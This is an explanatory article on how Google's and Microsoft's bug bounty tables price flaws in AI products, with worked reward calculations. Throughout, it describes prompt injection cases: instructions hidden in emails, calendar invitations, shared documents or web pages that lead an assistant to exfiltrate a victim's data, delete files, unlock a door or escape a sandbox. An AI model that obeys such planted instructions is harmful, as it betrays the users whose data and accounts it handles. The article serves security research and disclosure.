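# Bug bounty reward tables for AI vulnerabilities at major developers

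## How a bug bounty reward table sets a price

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report security flaws in its products, so that it can fix the flaws before an attacker uses them. The company sets no hours for these outsiders, usually called security researchers or bug hunters, and pays them only when it accepts something they find. Google has run a bug bounty for its websites since November 2010, and Microsoft, Apple, Meta and Amazon also run them.

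In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) read the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. About 40% paid bounties, another 16% ran formal programmes that accepted reports without paying for them, and 36% gave outsiders no public way to report a flaw. Only 33 programmes had public information on what they would pay for a flaw in an AI system.

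Programmes usually publish this information in a reward table, which lists the payment for each class of flaw and usually varies it by severity or product. Of those 33 programmes, 20 priced AI flaws on the same scale as other flaws, and 13 set separate ranges for them.

### Who decides, and why the price is public

A report goes first to triage, where the company's engineers check whether the flaw is real and how much damage it could do. Most reports stop there. The rest go to whoever sets the amount, which at Google is a committee. According to Google's *Our Rewards Philosophy*, senior product security staff meet weekly and start from the most dangerous attack they can construct from the flaw, including attacks the reporter missed. They pay once a quorum has voted and agreed. Several reports with one root cause normally earn one reward, and when the panel is unsure of the impact, it pays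 the higher amount. The panel considers only security impact, not bad publicity or legal risk, so a flaw that would make headlines without endangering any user's account or data earns no reward.

HackerOne's *Importance of Bounty Tables*, a guide from a firm that hosts bounty programmes for other companies, gives practical reasons for publishing fixed rewards instead of settling each one case by case. A researcher who reads that critical flaws earn between $1,000 and $3,000 will hope for $3,000 and argue if awarded $1,000. Fixed amounts reduce haggling and let staff decide faster, and researchers look for a clear pay structure when they choose where to spend their time. HackerOne has a product to sell and offers no data for these claims, but GitHub (2026), a code-hosting company with a large bounty programme, reached the same view from experience. It replaced its ranges with a single payout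 per severity level because the ranges had created uncertainty for researchers and extra work for its own team.

Published rewards also influence which flaws researchers look for. In July 2024 Google roughly tripled the top reward in its main programme and left rewards for one of the lowest product tiers unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google researchers with access to the internal records, compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. Reports of flaws in the most sensitive products rose by three a month, a large increase from a very low base. The total number of flaws reported also rose, from about 35 a month to 48, but tests of whether the higher rewards caused this increase were inconclusive. The programme did not attract more newcomers than before, but experienced researchers shifted towards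 higher-paying targets, and a small group of unusually productive new researchers joined them. The finding for the most sensitive products is firmer, though Wang, Banchio and colleagues warn that an outside event could have contributed to it.

### The classes of flaw

Each row of a reward table is a vulnerability class, a named type of flaw. Even in tables for AI products, many rows describe conventional flaws, which can exist without an AI model. In Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the company's AI assistant, 12 of the 14 rows are conventional. These conventional classes recur most often.

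| Conventional flaw | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Remote code execution | Runs commands of the attacker's choice on a company's server or a victim's device, from a distance |
| Deserialization of untrusted data | Sends data that a program rebuilds into working objects without proper checks, which can trigger code the attacker chose |
| Code injection | Gets a program to treat input as part of its own code and run it |
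| Server-side request forgery | Makes a company's server send requests to addresses the attacker picks, including internal ones closed to outsiders |
| Access control flaw | Reads or changes something that the system should have kept from that user, for instance by altering a record number in a web address |
| Cross-site scripting | Plants a script in a trusted web page, which then runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page |
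| Cross-site request forgery | Uses a hostile page to make a logged-in victim's browser send a request that the victim never intended |

The classes overlap, and vendors divide them differently, so rows with similar names at two companies may cover different flaws. Deserialization flaws often let an attacker execute code remotely. Microsoft gives deserialization its own row, while Google lists it as one example under remote code execution. Google also separates flaws that give access to its servers from flaws that affect a single victim's device or logged-in session, such as the two cross-site attacks.

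Attackers exploit AI-specific flaws through a model's behaviour, inputs, training data or weights (the numbers it learns in training). The best-known flaw is prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes a language model abandon its intended instructions. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre explains that this is possible because many such systems process instructions and data together, so the model may mistake the attacker's text for a trusted command. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides it in an email, web page or document that the model will read for someone else, and the model then acts against that person's interest.

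Many tables price a prompt injection by what the technique achieves. One such result is data exfiltration, the transfer of private data to an attacker. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* repeats an example from Google's list, an injected prompt that summarises all of a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker's account. In another example on the list, an injected prompt causes a Google Home device to unlock a door. Persistent context manipulation changes the victim's AI environment, such as by adding a false entry to an assistant's memory, so that the attack carries over into later conversations.

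Model theft means copying a model's architecture or weights. An attacker can do this by breaking into a server or by sending the model many questions and building a working equivalent from its answers. Microsoft classifies the second method as inferential information disclosure, its term for learning about a model's training data, inputs or internals by querying it. Microsoft's other main AI category, inference manipulation, means changing a model's response to a request without changing the model. It covers prompt injection and doctored inputs, such as a picture altered so that an image classifier mislabels it.

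A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to bypass its safeguards and produce output its developer has forbidden. The person who writes it normally also receives the output, so there is often no other user to protect, which is one reason Google has given for not paying for jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found 11 policies that mention jailbreaks, three of which accept them as eligible flaws.

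Most programmes also exclude offensive or wrong model output. Piao and colleagues counted 22 policy entries on harmful or insecure output, of which 12 exclude it, and seven on hallucination (the confident statement of falsehoods), of which six exclude it. The tables therefore offer no reward for reporting much of what the public would call AI misbehaviour.

### Severity, product tier and report quality

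Severity measures how much harm a flaw allows. HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* advises companies to start with a public rating system such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), then adjust for the damage to their own business. CVSS scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on its features. It was built for conventional software, and Microsoft has written a separate severity guide for AI.

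The November 2024 version of the guide rates prompt injection mainly by its consequence rather than its technique, so the same sentence hidden in an email could be classified in any of three ways. An injection is critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions in that user's name, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click, the severity drops one level, to important. If the attacker can only influence the text that the model produces, Microsoft calls it a content-related issue and assesses it outside the severity scale.

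Product tiers group products that share a price level. Intigriti's *Bounty tiers*, a help page from another bounty platform, gives two main reasons for using them. Some products matter more, and the page recommends putting these "Crown Jewels" in the top tier. Others have been tested so much that new flaws take longer to find, so researchers need a higher reward to make looking worthwhile. A high price can therefore reflect the value of the target or the scarcity of flaws in it, and the table does not show which. The top tier in Google's main web programme includes sites where a critical flaw could compromise a user's account. A flaw in a lower-tier product can still qualify for a higher tier if the researcher shows that it leads to equivalent damage.

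Rewards also depend on report quality, because vague reports take engineers more time. Under the rules Google had in February 2025, which it has since revised, a poor report earned half the listed amount and a good one earned the full amount. A report that also explained the root cause and proposed a fix earned one and a half times the listed amount. Instead of using a multiplier, Microsoft lists separate prices for high-, medium- and low-quality reports in the table itself. For a critical code injection flaw in Copilot, a low-quality report earns a third of what a high-quality one does.

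The last step in setting the price is to apply any bonuses and downgrades. Google's *Bonus Awards Rules* add a percentage to rewards for chosen products during announced periods. For example, a 50% bonus adds $500 to a $1,000 reward. Google's panel can also lower a reward by fixed steps if the attack needs a lot of help from the victim, requires access that an attacker would rarely have, or does only minor harm.

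The vendor has the final say on rewards. Microsoft may pay more than the listed maximum, may reject a submission it judges ineligible, and pays only the highest award when one report fits several rows. Google's panel decides the final amount, and Google may cancel the programme at any time. Vendors can also change their rates. After Google revised its Chrome browser rewards in 2026, SecurityWeek reported, researchers pointed out that some had fallen to a tenth of their previous value. Rewards can also depend on who the researcher is. Since July 2026, GitHub has kept a second table for invited researchers with a record of good findings, and it pays them at least three times the public rate for a flaw of the same severity.

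### From the table to a payment

For most programmes the arithmetic comes down to one line:

payment = (base reward − any downgrade) × multiplier + bonuses

The base reward is the amount in the table where the row for the vulnerability class meets the column for the product tier or severity. The multiplier adjusts for report quality and, in some programmes, novelty. Where a vendor's table already accounts for quality, as Microsoft's does, the multiplier is 1.

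A hypothetical company sells an AI assistant for email. Its table offers $10,000 for an attack that changes a victim's data in a flagship product and $8,000 for one that steals the data. Excellent reports earn 1.2 times the base and poor ones earn half, and this month the company is adding 25% to every reward for the assistant. A researcher discovers that instructions hidden in a calendar invitation make the assistant forward the victim's messages to a stranger. This is data exfiltration by indirect prompt injection, which has a base reward of $8,000. The victim must first approve a confusing dialogue box, so the panel lowers the reward one step to $6,000. The report is excellent, which raises the reward to $7,200, and the monthly bonus adds $1,800, for a total of $9,000. A poor report of the same flaw would have earned $3,750.

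The company could truthfully advertise this programme with its highest base reward, $10,000, or with the most a single report can earn after every multiplier and bonus, $15,000. It could also advertise the amount researchers typically receive, but no table lists that figure.

News reports often don't distinguish between the top base reward and the maximum reward. When Google opened a bounty programme for its AI products in October 2025, the top base reward was $20,000 and the maximum was $30,000. SecurityWeek gave the top base figure as the highest reward, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* put the maximum in its headline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* opened with "base rewards of up to $30,000" but correctly gave the top base reward as $20,000 a few paragraphs later.

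A typical payment is much further from either figure. In the records that Wang and colleagues studied, Google paid an average of $1,507 per flaw when its top listed reward was $31,337. After the July 2024 increase, the average was $4,175 and the top listed reward was $101,010. In both periods, the average flaw earned about 4 or 5% of the top listed reward. These averages exclude special grants and live events. They also exclude reports that never led to a confirmed flaw, so an ordinary submission earned even less.

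## Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program

Google launched a separate bounty programme for AI flaws in October 2025. For the two years before that, it handled them under its Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program, which deals with problems that are not quite software bugs. The current reward table still includes abuse categories, and Google pays much less for them than for the security categories.

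### AI flaws under the Abuse programme

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defines an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary security hole, but an abuse risk often comes with the feature itself, so they keep the feature and limit its use. One of Google's examples is a social app that lets people import their contacts to see which friends already use it. If the app doesn't cap lookups, a spammer can import an unlimited number of contacts and build a database of the app's users. Another example is a way to post enough fake Google Maps reviews, undetected, to change a listing's rating. To qualify, a researcher must report the method, not just point to one business with suspicious ratings.

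Prompt injection resembles these cases in that a model that follows an instruction in an email is reading text and acting on it much as its designers intended, and there may be no single line of code to correct. *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* (Richardson and Hansen, 2023) announced Google's bounty for generative AI on October 26, 2023. Google (2023) published criteria for AI reports that month, grouping attacks by technique, and much the same wording was still in the Abuse programme's rules in March 2025.

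| Technique | What Google accepted | What Google excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | Injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account or assets; injections into tools whose answers drive decisions about other users; extraction of a model's initial instructions, if they contain sensitive information | Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other bad content in the researcher's own session |
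| Training data extraction | Word-for-word recovery of training examples that leak sensitive, non-public information | Recovery of public or harmless information |
| Manipulating models | Backdoors and tampered training data, if the model's output then changes a victim's account or data | The same attacks where the output has no such effect |
| Adversarial perturbation | Inputs that reliably make a security control misclassify something, to the attacker's advantage | Wrong classifications with no convincing route to harm |
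| Model theft | Extraction of the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model | Inexact copies, and copies of models that are not confidential |

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger with a particular input. Adversarial perturbation means altering an input so that the model reliably gives a badly wrong answer, for example by changing a file so that it passes a malware filter. Google accepted such an attack only if the wrong answer defeated a security control.

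Google also excluded anything an attacker could already do with other tools, such as getting a chatbot to answer a dangerous question when the same answer is already online. Copyright complaints and flaws Google already knew about were ineligible too.

None of these techniques had its own reward amount. The panel rated each report for impact and probability, then used the two ratings to set the reward.

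| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium probability | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| Low probability | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Public credit only |

(The odd amounts are a hacker joke: 1337 spells "leet", short for elite, in digits.)

Impact depended on the harm users might suffer, such as privacy violations or financial loss, and on how many users were at risk. Probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand, such as the victim's ID or access to their device, and on how likely the victim was to notice.

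A researcher might hide an instruction in a shared document that makes Google's assistant delete the owner's files when the owner asks for a summary. The impact is high. The panel might rate the probability as medium, because the attack works only if the owner asks the assistant about that document. The reward would then be between $3,133.70 and $5,000. A different probability rating could raise it to $13,337 or lower it to $1,337, and the researcher could not know in advance which rating the panel would choose.

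The same report also looks like a security flaw, since an outsider has destroyed another person's data, and Google listed rewards for security flaws in a separate table. The Abuse rules did little to clarify which table applied. Google wrote in them that its AI criteria covered both traditional security vulnerabilities and risks specific to AI, but it listed rewards there only for abuse.

In October 2025, Google security engineering managers Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett acknowledged that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", in a post quoted by TechRadar. They added that there had been confusion about how the company handled AI-related abuse. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes the separate AI programme as a way to give researchers more clarity about scope and reward amounts.

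### Which flaws and products the new programme covers

*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced the new programme on October 6, 2025, together with CodeMender, an AI agent that automatically improves code security. By then, Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products.

Under the program's rules, a flaw counts as an AI issue only if interaction with a language model or another generative system is an integral part of it, Infosecurity Magazine reported. A flaw in an AI product therefore does not automatically qualify. For example, a cross-site scripting flaw on a chatbot's web page would work just as well without the chatbot, so it belongs with Google's conventional flaws.

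Google sorts its AI products into three tiers, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The flagship tier contains the AI features of Google Search, the Gemini apps and core Google Workspace applications such as Gmail, Drive, Sheets and Calendar. The standard tier contains AI Studio (where developers try out Google's models), the coding agent Jules, and the AI features of less central Workspace applications. The "other" tier covers AI features elsewhere in Google's products, with some exceptions. In 2025, Google added reward categories for flaws in Chrome's AI features to the browser's own bounty programme.

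The programme still excludes jailbreaks, alignment issues and hallucinations. Google says a bounty programme is the wrong format for content problems. It asks researchers to report them through each product's feedback tools and to include the model and context.

News reports disagree about whether the programme covers prompt injection. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* (Miliani, 2025) and SecurityWeek list it among the things Google will not consider, while SQ Magazine lists it among the programme's targets. Both descriptions are partly right. Google pays nothing for showing only that a model will follow an attacker's instruction, but it pays up to $20,000 if that instruction results in an attack on someone else that is listed in the reward table.

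### The October 2025 matrix

The matrix has two categories for security issues (S1 and S2) and six for abuse issues (A1 to A6). For most abuse categories, the amounts below are caps reported in Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* and Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*. "No higher" means no more than the amount to its left.

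| Category | Flagship | Standard | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: Rogue actions | $20,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| S2: Sensitive data exfiltration | $15,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| A1: Phishing enablement | Up to $5,000 | No higher | No higher |
| A2: Model theft | Up to $5,000 | No higher | No higher |
| A3: Context manipulation | Up to $5,000 | No higher | No higher |
| A4: Access control bypass | Below $5,000 | No higher | No higher |
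| A5: Unauthorized product usage | Below $5,000 | No higher | No higher |
| A6: Cross-user denial of service | Below $5,000 | $100 | No higher |

A rogue action changes the victim's account or data with a clear security impact. Google's example is the Google Home attack that unlocks a door. That requirement presumably rules out harmless changes, such as when an outsider tricks an assistant into renaming a calendar entry.

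Sensitive data exfiltration means leaking private information without the user's approval, as in the email-summary attack described earlier.

To qualify as phishing enablement, an attack must plant HTML on a Google-branded site. The HTML must persist and appear to other users, and the page must lack Google's warning about user-generated content. The panel must also find the result a convincing lure. A fake login box that appears only in the researcher's own chat would not qualify.

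For model theft, the attacker has to extract a confidential model's parameters completely and in detail. The old rule similarly excluded inexact copies. An imitation built from a model's answers is unlikely to qualify because its weights differ from the original's, even if it behaves the same way.

Context manipulation, such as planting a false entry in an assistant's memory, may not benefit the attacker at first. If the false memory later made the assistant send out private files, the report would also describe sensitive data exfiltration, for which Google's reward in a flagship product is three times that for context manipulation.

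The last three categories cover lesser harms. SecurityWeek's summary of the scope lists data exfiltration twice, once specifically for sensitive information. The other mention appears to refer to access control bypass, where an attacker reaches data that should be off limits but is not especially private. Unauthorized product usage means enabling features on Google's servers without permission, such as using a paid feature for free at Google's expense. Cross-user denial of service makes a product persistently unavailable to someone else, so crashing one's own session earns nothing. A report of this kind for a standard product pays $100, which Miliani identifies as the lowest reward in the programme.

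### How the prices changed

The matrix groups attacks by what the attacker achieves, whereas the old criteria grouped them by technique. Backdoors, tampered training sets and hidden instructions in emails used to have separate entries, but under the matrix all three would presumably earn the reward for a rogue action if they changed a victim's data. Adversarial perturbation no longer has its own category, so a researcher who fools a security control with a doctored input has to show that the result fits one of the matrix's eight categories. The change also removes much of the guesswork for researchers, who can usually tell what an attack did and which product it affected, and no longer have to predict how the panel will rate its probability.

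The researcher with the shared document would now receive a base reward of $20,000, because Drive is a flagship product and deleting files is a rogue action. That is at least four times the likely reward under the Abuse table. Previously, even a report that the panel rated high for both impact and probability could earn no more than $13,337.

The maximum reward for model theft, by contrast, seems to have fallen. Google said in the old rules that protecting its models was a high priority, and stealing an exact copy of one could in principle have earned $13,337. The maximum is now $5,000. The actual fall may be smaller, or there may have been none, because the old panel judged impact mainly by harm to users. Stolen weights mainly harm Google, so the panel might never have given such a theft its highest rating.

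In the security categories, the reward depends less on the product than one might expect. Sensitive data exfiltration earns $15,000 in both flagship and standard products. It earns $10,000 in "other" products, which is twice the most that Google offers for any abuse issue in Gmail or Search. A researcher would therefore earn more by finding a leak of private data in a minor product than an abuse issue in a famous one, if the two were equally hard to find.

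### From $20,000 to $30,000

Google applies the multipliers for report quality and novelty that it uses in its main bounty programme, and by its own account these can raise a single reward to $30,000. The two multipliers together therefore come to at most 1.5:

$20,000 × quality × novelty = $30,000, so quality × novelty = 1.5

Suppose that the researcher's report on the shared document traces the root cause and proposes a fix that works. Suppose also that the panel has not seen this kind of attack before. If excellent quality were worth a factor of 1.2 and high novelty a factor of 1.25, the calculation would run:

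- base reward for a rogue action in a flagship product: $20,000
- after the quality multiplier: $20,000 × 1.2 = $24,000
- after the novelty multiplier: $24,000 × 1.25 = $30,000

These two factors are examples, and any pair that multiplies to 1.5 gives the same total. In February 2025, an exceptional report earned the full factor of 1.5 in Google's main programme on quality alone. In the AI programme, a well-written report of a familiar attack should earn somewhat less than the maximum, because part of the increase now depends on novelty.

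The same calculation gives the maximum for every other reward in the matrix. Sensitive data exfiltration could earn up to $22,500 in a flagship or standard product, and a rogue action in an "other" product could earn up to $15,000. The best abuse report could earn $7,500, and the $100 reward for denial of service could rise to $150. Google's occasional time-limited bonuses would presumably be added to these maximums, since Google derived its $30,000 figure from quality and novelty alone.

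### The single panel and the theft of model weights

A single Google panel now reviews both abuse and security reports. Google says the panel "will issue the highest reward possible across the abuse and security tables", so a researcher no longer loses money by describing a security flaw as abuse. When a flaw fits several categories, the panel looks for the one with the highest reward and does not add the rewards together.

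The rule matters most for model weights, because the reward for stealing them depends heavily on the method. An attacker who recovers a model's parameters by sending it carefully chosen queries has to interact with the model, so the attack is an AI issue and the matrix caps the reward at $5,000.

An attacker could also steal the same weights through a conventional flaw in a server that stores them, without using the model at all. If the flaw lets the attacker run commands on the server, it is remote code execution, for which Google's general table listed up to $101,010 in February 2025. That is about twenty times the cap for model theft, although Google would lose the same file in both cases.

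A researcher can earn the larger sum without copying the weights, and should not try to copy them. In its general rules, Google tells researchers to report a potential flaw as soon as they discover it, without looking through other people's data. Proof that commands run on the server should be enough, since the panel works out the worst possible attack itself.

A third attack could combine the two routes. A coding agent such as Jules normally runs programs inside a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the system. A researcher's prompt might get the agent to break out and run commands on a Google server. The prompt makes this an AI issue, but Google's general table lists sandbox escapes as an example of remote code execution. Under the old arrangement, the researcher might have worried about which programme to send the report to. The single panel should now pay the conventional reward,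 although it keeps discretion over the final amount.

The $5,000 listed for "model theft" is therefore Google's maximum reward for one way of taking a model, and a poor measure of how much Google values the weights. The label S1 can also cause confusion, because it means rogue actions in the AI matrix but unrestricted access to a server's files or database in Google's general table.

### Changes in 2026

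As far as public announcements show, the October 2025 matrix still applied in early December 2026, with the same categories, tiers and amounts. Google revised its other reward programmes during the year, in some cases because of AI.

When Google cut many of its rewards for Chrome flaws, it also began to phase out bonuses introduced only the year before. SecurityWeek linked that decision to a surge in AI-driven submissions. Google still offered up to $250,000 for a full chain of flaws that takes over the browser. In October, it partially reversed the cuts by quadrupling the base rewards for memory safety flaws, which let an attacker read or overwrite memory that should be out of reach (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*).

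Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reported that invalid, AI-generated reports had overwhelmed Google's reviewers, and that the company had stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme. The AI programme could face the same problem, since anyone can ask a chatbot to write a plausible account of a prompt injection. Google has required researchers from the start to verify their findings themselves and explain the threat in plain language.

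Rewards for the most serious conventional flaws kept rising. *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (Arghire, 2026) describes a new top reward for research into Google's cloud architecture that demonstrates full administrative control. The $250,000 reward is more than eight times the $30,000 maximum for an AI flaw.

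## Microsoft's Copilot bounty

Microsoft's Copilot bounty initially covered only AI-specific flaws. Microsoft added conventional flaws to the reward table in January 2025. By May 2026, the highest rewards were all for conventional flaws, and the maximum for an AI-specific flaw had dropped from $30,000 to $8,000. However, Microsoft still offers $30,000 for the same AI-specific flaws in its business software, more than it offers there for code injection.

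### Three classes at one price

In August 2023, Microsoft added three categories of AI flaw to the scale its engineers use to rate severity (Microsoft, 2023). They were inference manipulation, inferential information disclosure, and model manipulation. Model manipulation meant changing the model itself, for example by tampering with its training data. On October 12, 2023, Microsoft opened a bounty for the AI features of its search engine Bing, and the three categories became the rows of the bounty's first reward table. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft launches AI bounty program to find vulnerabilities* reproduced the table, in which all three rows had the same rewards.

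| Report quality | Critical | Important | Moderate or low |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $15,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Medium | $10,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| Low | $6,000 | $2,000 | $0 |

The launch rules also listed examples of what Microsoft wanted reported, including ways to break the barrier that kept one Bing conversation from affecting another, get around the limits on chat sessions, and reveal Bing's "internal workings and prompts". Microsoft dropped its list of eligible flaws in November 2024 and referred researchers to the severity scale instead. Under the current scale, extracting a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) does not count as a vulnerability, and the bounty rules exclude it.

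The programme moved from Bing to Copilot in April 2024. On November 19, 2024, Microsoft increased the rewards, doubling the maximum to $30,000. In December the table still had only its three original rows, each with a maximum reward of $30,000.

Microsoft extended the bounty to conventional flaws on January 21, 2025. Techzine counted 14 types of flaw after the change, including 11 new ones, all conventional. In February, Microsoft announced in *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* that it would pay up to $5,000 for flaws of moderate severity, which had previously earned nothing. The programme also began to use Microsoft's severity scale for online services alongside the one for AI.

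SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Expands Copilot Bug Bounty Program, Increases Payouts* noted that the $30,000 maximum had not changed. According to eWeek, a poor report of a moderate flaw might earn just $250. eWeek's examples of moderate flaws included a way to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data.

### From $30,000 to $8,000

The table below compares the highest listed reward for each class in December 2024 and May 2026.

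| Vulnerability class | December 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference manipulation | $30,000 | $8,000 |
| Inferential information disclosure | $30,000 | $8,000 |
| Model manipulation | $30,000 | No row |
| Deserialization of untrusted data; code injection | No row | $30,000 |
| Authentication issues; SQL and command injection; server-side request forgery; improper access control | No row | $20,000 |
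| Information disclosure | No row | $12,000 |
| Cross-site scripting; cross-site request forgery; web security misconfiguration; cross-origin access issues; improper input validation | No row | $8,000 |

(An authentication issue lets an attacker get past a login. SQL and command injection slip the attacker's commands into a database query or an operating system, and a cross-origin flaw lets one website reach data that belongs to another.)

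For the two AI-specific classes that remain, the fall is:

($30,000 − $8,000) ÷ $30,000 = 73%

The new award is also well below the original one. A critical prompt injection with an excellent report would have earned $15,000 in the programme's first week, when the product was a search engine chatbot. The maximum award for an important-severity flaw fell from $6,000 at launch to $4,000. Only moderate flaws earn more than in 2023, at up to $1,000. The $5,000 that Microsoft advertised for moderate flaws in February 2025 now applies only to deserialization and code injection.

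The cut most likely came on May 16, 2025, in a revision that Microsoft described only as "Updated bounty award table." In February, Techzine still listed model manipulation and code injection among the flaws with the highest rewards. Microsoft logged no other change to the awards before September 16, when it removed the model manipulation row. The entries from then until May 2026 concern products, links, wording and test accounts. The date is a little less certain for inference manipulation and inferential information disclosure, because Techzine did not say which reward band they were in. Microsoft could have lowered those two in January, when it added the conventional flaws.

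The same revision probably also added a row for ordinary information disclosure. Techzine's list of the 11 new types does not include it, but by May 2026 it had its own row at $12,000. The table still has 14 rows because this addition offset the removal of model manipulation. Some leaks that would once have fitted only an AI row may therefore now qualify for a higher reward.

Microsoft said it removed the model manipulation category to match its severity scale for AI, which no longer includes it. A researcher who finds a way to tamper with Copilot's training data now has to fit the report into another category. If the data can be reached through a poorly protected data store, for instance, the flaw might count as improper access control, which pays up to $20,000. Microsoft can also pay for some reports outside a programme's scope under its Standard Award Policy.

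### How severity sets the amount

The Copilot table now lists two awards for each class and severity, one for a complete report and a much lower one for an incomplete report. Low-severity flaws earn nothing in any class.

A complete report of a critical prompt injection earns $8,000, or $4,000 if the victim has to click. Reports of content issues earn nothing.

For inferential information disclosure, Microsoft bases severity on how secret the information is. It sorts information into highly confidential, confidential, general and public, using definitions from Microsoft's scale for online services. Combining the severity ratings with the Copilot prices gives these rewards for a complete report:

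| What the attacker learns through the model | Confidential or highly confidential | General |
|---|---|---|
| The model's architecture or weights | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Whole records from the training data | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| A missing detail of a record the attacker partly knows | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| What another user typed | $4,000 | $0 |
| Whether a given record was in the training data | $1,000 | $0 |
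| A sensitive fact about the training data as a whole | $1,000 | $0 |

Microsoft pays nothing for public information in any of these cases, and it pays the class's full $8,000 only for the theft of a confidential model. Someone who gets Copilot to repeat another user's confidential messages can normally expect $4,000, though Microsoft treats the ratings as guidelines and also considers how easy the attack is.

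Microsoft defines model theft more broadly than Google does, including copies that merely behave like the original. The reward for it may be hard to claim for Copilot, because Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. It might therefore pay nothing for a copy of one of those models extracted through Copilot.

### How a prompt injection could earn $12,000

Microsoft's rule of paying only the highest applicable award often matters for prompt injections, because the technique and its result may belong to different vulnerability classes.

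Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page. A victim opens the page in Microsoft's Edge browser, where Copilot can read it, and the instructions make Copilot send the victim's earlier conversations to the attacker's server. If the attack requires no further action by the victim, it is critical and qualifies for $8,000 as inference manipulation or $12,000 as information disclosure. The researcher would receive only the larger award. If Microsoft's engineers decide that the victim has to do something first, such as ask for a summary, the awards drop to $4,000 and $6,000.

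It is uncertain whether Microsoft would accept the second classification. Its AI severity scale lists the theft of another user's data by prompt injection under inference manipulation, which suggests an award of $8,000. But the attack ends in an ordinary leak, because Copilot already had access to the conversations and the attacker did not have to infer anything from the model's behaviour. The highest-award rule would also have little purpose if each report could match only one row. If Microsoft pays such attacks as information disclosure, the fall since December 2024 is 60% for them, not 73%.

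An injected prompt that makes Copilot run the attacker's code on a Microsoft server might qualify for a higher reward, $30,000, as code injection. The researcher would have to show that the code ran, because a chatbot can generate fake output for a program it never executed. Microsoft specifically excludes reports of such hallucinations. It also excludes prompt injections that affect only the person typing them.

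The same technique can therefore earn from $0 to $30,000. Every row in the table lists at least $8,000 for a critical flaw with a complete report, so the AI rows set the minimum award for critical prompt injections. The researcher earns more only if the result also fits a better-paid conventional class.

### Complete and incomplete reports

Until October 2026, each cell of the table listed three award amounts, one each for low-, medium- and high-quality reports. *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC*, a guide from Microsoft's security response centre, explains these levels. A low-quality report contained enough information to reproduce the flaw but no reliable demonstration. A medium-quality report added a demonstration that worked consistently and had no unnecessary steps. A high-quality report also explained correctly why the attack worked.

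Microsoft (2026) replaced these levels with two, "Complete" and "Not Complete", for reports submitted on or after October 20. In the Copilot table, a complete report now earns what a high-quality one used to earn, and an incomplete report earns a tenth of that.

| Critical flaw | High | Medium | Low | Complete | Not Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference manipulation or inferential information disclosure | $8,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 | $800 |
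| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $3,000 |

Rewards at the middle level fell the most. A researcher used to earn $5,000 for reliably demonstrating a critical prompt injection without analysing it. The new rules require a detailed technical analysis, including the root cause as far as possible, so the same report would now count as incomplete and earn $800. The lowest reward in the programme fell from $250 to $100.

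A complete report must also state the conditions the attack needs, what the attacker gains, and which product and version it affects. Microsoft judges completeness on the first submission. Its engineers may ask for more information later, but a researcher who supplies a required item only after the first submission may not receive the full award.

These requirements may be harder to meet for AI-specific flaws than for conventional ones. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so an injection that worked repeatedly for a researcher may fail when Microsoft's engineers try it. Outsiders also cannot inspect the model to find out why an injection worked. Microsoft asks for the root cause only "to the extent possible", but it still asks for a reliable demonstration. Researchers reporting Copilot flaws must include the conversation's ID, which they get by typing "/id" in the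 chat, so Microsoft can at least identify the exchange in which the attack succeeded.

A complete report does not affect the severity rating. Microsoft assesses severity separately, and a thorough account of a low-severity flaw still earns nothing.

### Temporary rewards and the Microsoft 365 Copilot table

Microsoft sometimes pays more than its standard reward tables list for a limited time. Much of this happens through Zero Day Quest, a hacking contest with an open research challenge and a live event for selected researchers. On November 19, 2024, the day the Copilot rewards went up, Microsoft added temporary multipliers to its bounty for Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, two lines of business software. It removed them on March 3, 2025, after the research challenge ended. For Copilot, Microsoft instead raised the listed rewards, and the $30,000 maximum was still in place in February 2025.

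Microsoft also ran a "flash challenge" for Copilot from March 26 to April 3, 2025. That August, Microsoft (2025) said Zero Day Quest would return annually with new challenges and multipliers. Payments during these events are therefore a poor guide to what Microsoft normally pays for a flaw.

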